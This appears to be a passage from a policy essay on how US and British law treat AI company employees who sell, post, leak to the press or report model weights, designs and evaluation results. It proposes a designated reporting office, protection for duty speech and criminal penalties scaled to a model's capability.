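Designs are also hard to protect without restricting what people say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal or leak them, and treat casual conversations and conference talks as major risks. At their two highest levels of protection, a company might restrict researchers' travel and communication. These rules could stop a spy, but they could also stop a safety researcher from telling an evaluator that a new architecture hides a model's reasoning, as the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra partly does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at a much higher level than its designs.

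Evaluation materials and results are often stored together, but they should be treated differently. A hundred questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, could help someone make one, and publishing them would spoil the test. The public can usually understand that a model answered 90 of them correctly without seeing the questions. If an employee thought the company had made the test too easy, the public might need to see some of them, but it would be better to give them to an outside expert than to publish them.

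A result can also be too detailed to publish safely. Reporting that a model found a way into hospital networks warns people about the risk, but publishing a transcript of the attack could help someone repeat it. A transcript containing nuclear weapon designs might already be a state secret. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* discusses what this means for safety evaluations.

### What would happen in the four model cases?

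The table applies the law to the four hypothetical employees, assuming that the American ones work in California. Britain is the European example, partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. No government has classified the material in any of the cases.

| Case | Likely offences and claims | Defences and protections | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale, US | Economic espionage, trade secret theft; an export offence if the weights need a licence | None based on motive | Whether the company protected the weights well enough |
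| The sale, Britain | Disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power, up to 14 years; possibly the offence carrying life | None based on motive | Whether weights are "protected information", which the life offence requires |
| The posting, US | Trade secret theft under federal or Californian law; a civil claim | The employee intended no economic benefit; export rules exempt published files | Whether prosecutors can prove the intended benefit |
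| The posting, Britain | Possibly fraud by abuse of position; a claim for breach of confidence | National security offences need a link to a foreign power | Whether the employee dishonestly intended the company's loss |
| The press disclosure, US | A contract claim, perhaps a trade secret claim; prosecution unlikely | The result may have no value to a rival; little protection from dismissal | Whether the result is a trade secret |
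| The press disclosure, Britain | A claim for breach of confidence | A public-interest defence; protection from dismissal on strict conditions | Whether going to the press was reasonable |
| The report, US | Usually none for telling an official; a contract claim for telling an evaluator | Immunity for reporting suspected violations; Californian law protects some staff who tell officials | Whether a lawful danger is serious enough, and the employee's job covered |
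| The report, Britain | Usually none for telling the right official; possibly a claim for telling an evaluator | Protection for telling listed officials; stricter conditions for evaluators | Whether any listed body covers the danger |

The sale is the easiest case to prosecute in both countries. The buyer is a foreign state, so prosecutors would not have the problem they had with Ding, whose contacts they could not tie to the Chinese government at the time of the thefts. In the United States, the employee's best defense would be evidence that the company had been careless with its weights.

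The largest gap in the law concerns public posting. An employee who posts weights makes them available to every foreign state and to criminals, yet is less certain to be convicted than one who sells them to a single buyer. British law is even less suited to this case than American law, because Britain has no general crime of stealing information. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained the proof of an exam paper before the exam. The court held that he could not be guilty of stealing the confidential information in it, because information is not property under the law of theft. The same reasoning would apply to an employee who copied an AI evaluation.

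British prosecutors might instead use the offence of fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison. They would have to show that the employee's position involved safeguarding the company's financial interests, and that the employee dishonestly abused it, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. An employee who posted the company's main product for free would almost certainly expect the company to lose money. Whether a jury would consider an openly political act dishonest is harder to predict.

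Britain gives employees who disclose information to the press more protection than the United States does. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who goes to a journalist must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or a listed official first, or reasonably fear retaliation for doing so. The Act relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures, and an employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove the protection.

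The employee would still be taking a considerable risk. A tribunal might decide much later that the danger was too speculative, or that the employee should have waited for the company's reply. An American employee would have fewer grounds to contest a dismissal but might never face a criminal charge, since merely embarrassing a company does not give its competitor an economic benefit.

Reporting to an outside evaluator is still awkward in both countries. British law treats an unlisted evaluator much like any other outsider, and American law offers almost no protection. If the company has already authorised the employee to talk to the evaluator, the dispute may be about the limits of that permission, as Tomek Korbak's was.

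### A graduated system

Many proposals would give employees a safer way to report to officials. LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline that can handle technical secrets securely. It warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one of the competitor's employees. LawAI suggests that lawmakers worried about this could protect only reports made to the designated office. In a separate commentary on California, it adds that such an office would reassure employees that someone would use their information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that a clear reporting process can improve accountability while protecting trade secrets and public safety.

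The office would need staff with clearances, because some reports would contain classified test results or nuclear information. It would also need people who can interpret an evaluation. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving these reports have ready access to technical experts. They also want deadlines, citing the EU's requirements to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Finally, they want agencies to publish anonymised figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them.

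Making one office the only protected recipient would be a mistake, however. LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's export bureau as a suitable recipient before the department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. An engineer might hesitate to report a fixable flaw to officials who could shut down the product overnight. The Gabbard complaint also shows the risk of letting an office control the channel for complaints against it. A second route, to Congress or an inspector general, would reduce both problems.

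Ganz and Koch would also protect outside evaluators and "duty speech", meaning concerns that people raise as part of their normal work. Without this protection, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. This could matter to someone in Korbak's position. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public in the United States, because they consider this unprecedented there. This cautious political judgement would leave the press disclosure unprotected even if the official channel failed.

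Another approach puts duties on the company. In September 2026 two senators introduced S. 5601, which would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of model weights. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. Read broadly, this could force a company to report a dangerous new AI ability that an employee might otherwise have to leak. But the bill would cover only companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. Another RAND report, on enforcing AI security, sets out wider options, from binding government standards for high-risk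 developers to certification by an industry group.

Congress could also scale criminal penalties to the capability a leak releases. Current law does this badly. Sentencing for trade secret theft depends heavily on the owner's financial loss, which may be large for a harmless but popular model and small for a dangerous one that the company never meant to sell. A better law might work as follows:

1. An independent body lists models whose release would add substantially to what people can already do with free ones, and removes them when free models catch up.
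2. Everyone who can copy a listed model's weights receives written notice.
3. Knowingly releasing those weights without permission is a crime, whether or not anyone pays, with a higher maximum if they go to a foreign state.
4. Leaks of designs and test materials stay under trade secret law, with a separate offence for knowingly releasing hazardous instructions.
5. Leaking an unclassified result creates no new offence, and an employee sued or dismissed for it can argue that the disclosure served the public.

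This would close the gap for posted weights without criminalising every conversation about AI research. It would also justify refusing a public-interest defence to someone who releases a listed model, because that person could have described the danger instead. Engineers would need the notice to know which models the law covered, because the government's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities is classified.

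Measuring capability is the main difficulty. Testers may miss an ability that more training later brings out, and a list of models based on the previous generation's tests may omit the most dangerous one. Officials might also list too many models, much as they classify too many documents, so developers and researchers would need a way to appeal. Requiring two people to approve any copying would do more to stop an employee who acts from conviction than adding ten years to the maximum sentence.

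If a government went further and took over AI development, as Aschenbrenner expects, the same test result could become classified, and leaking it to a journalist could fall under the Espionage Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected communication channels, formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protections for such a project. It would also let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. These safeguards would need to be in place before the project began, because researchers who later discovered that the channels did not work could no longer lawfully tell the public.
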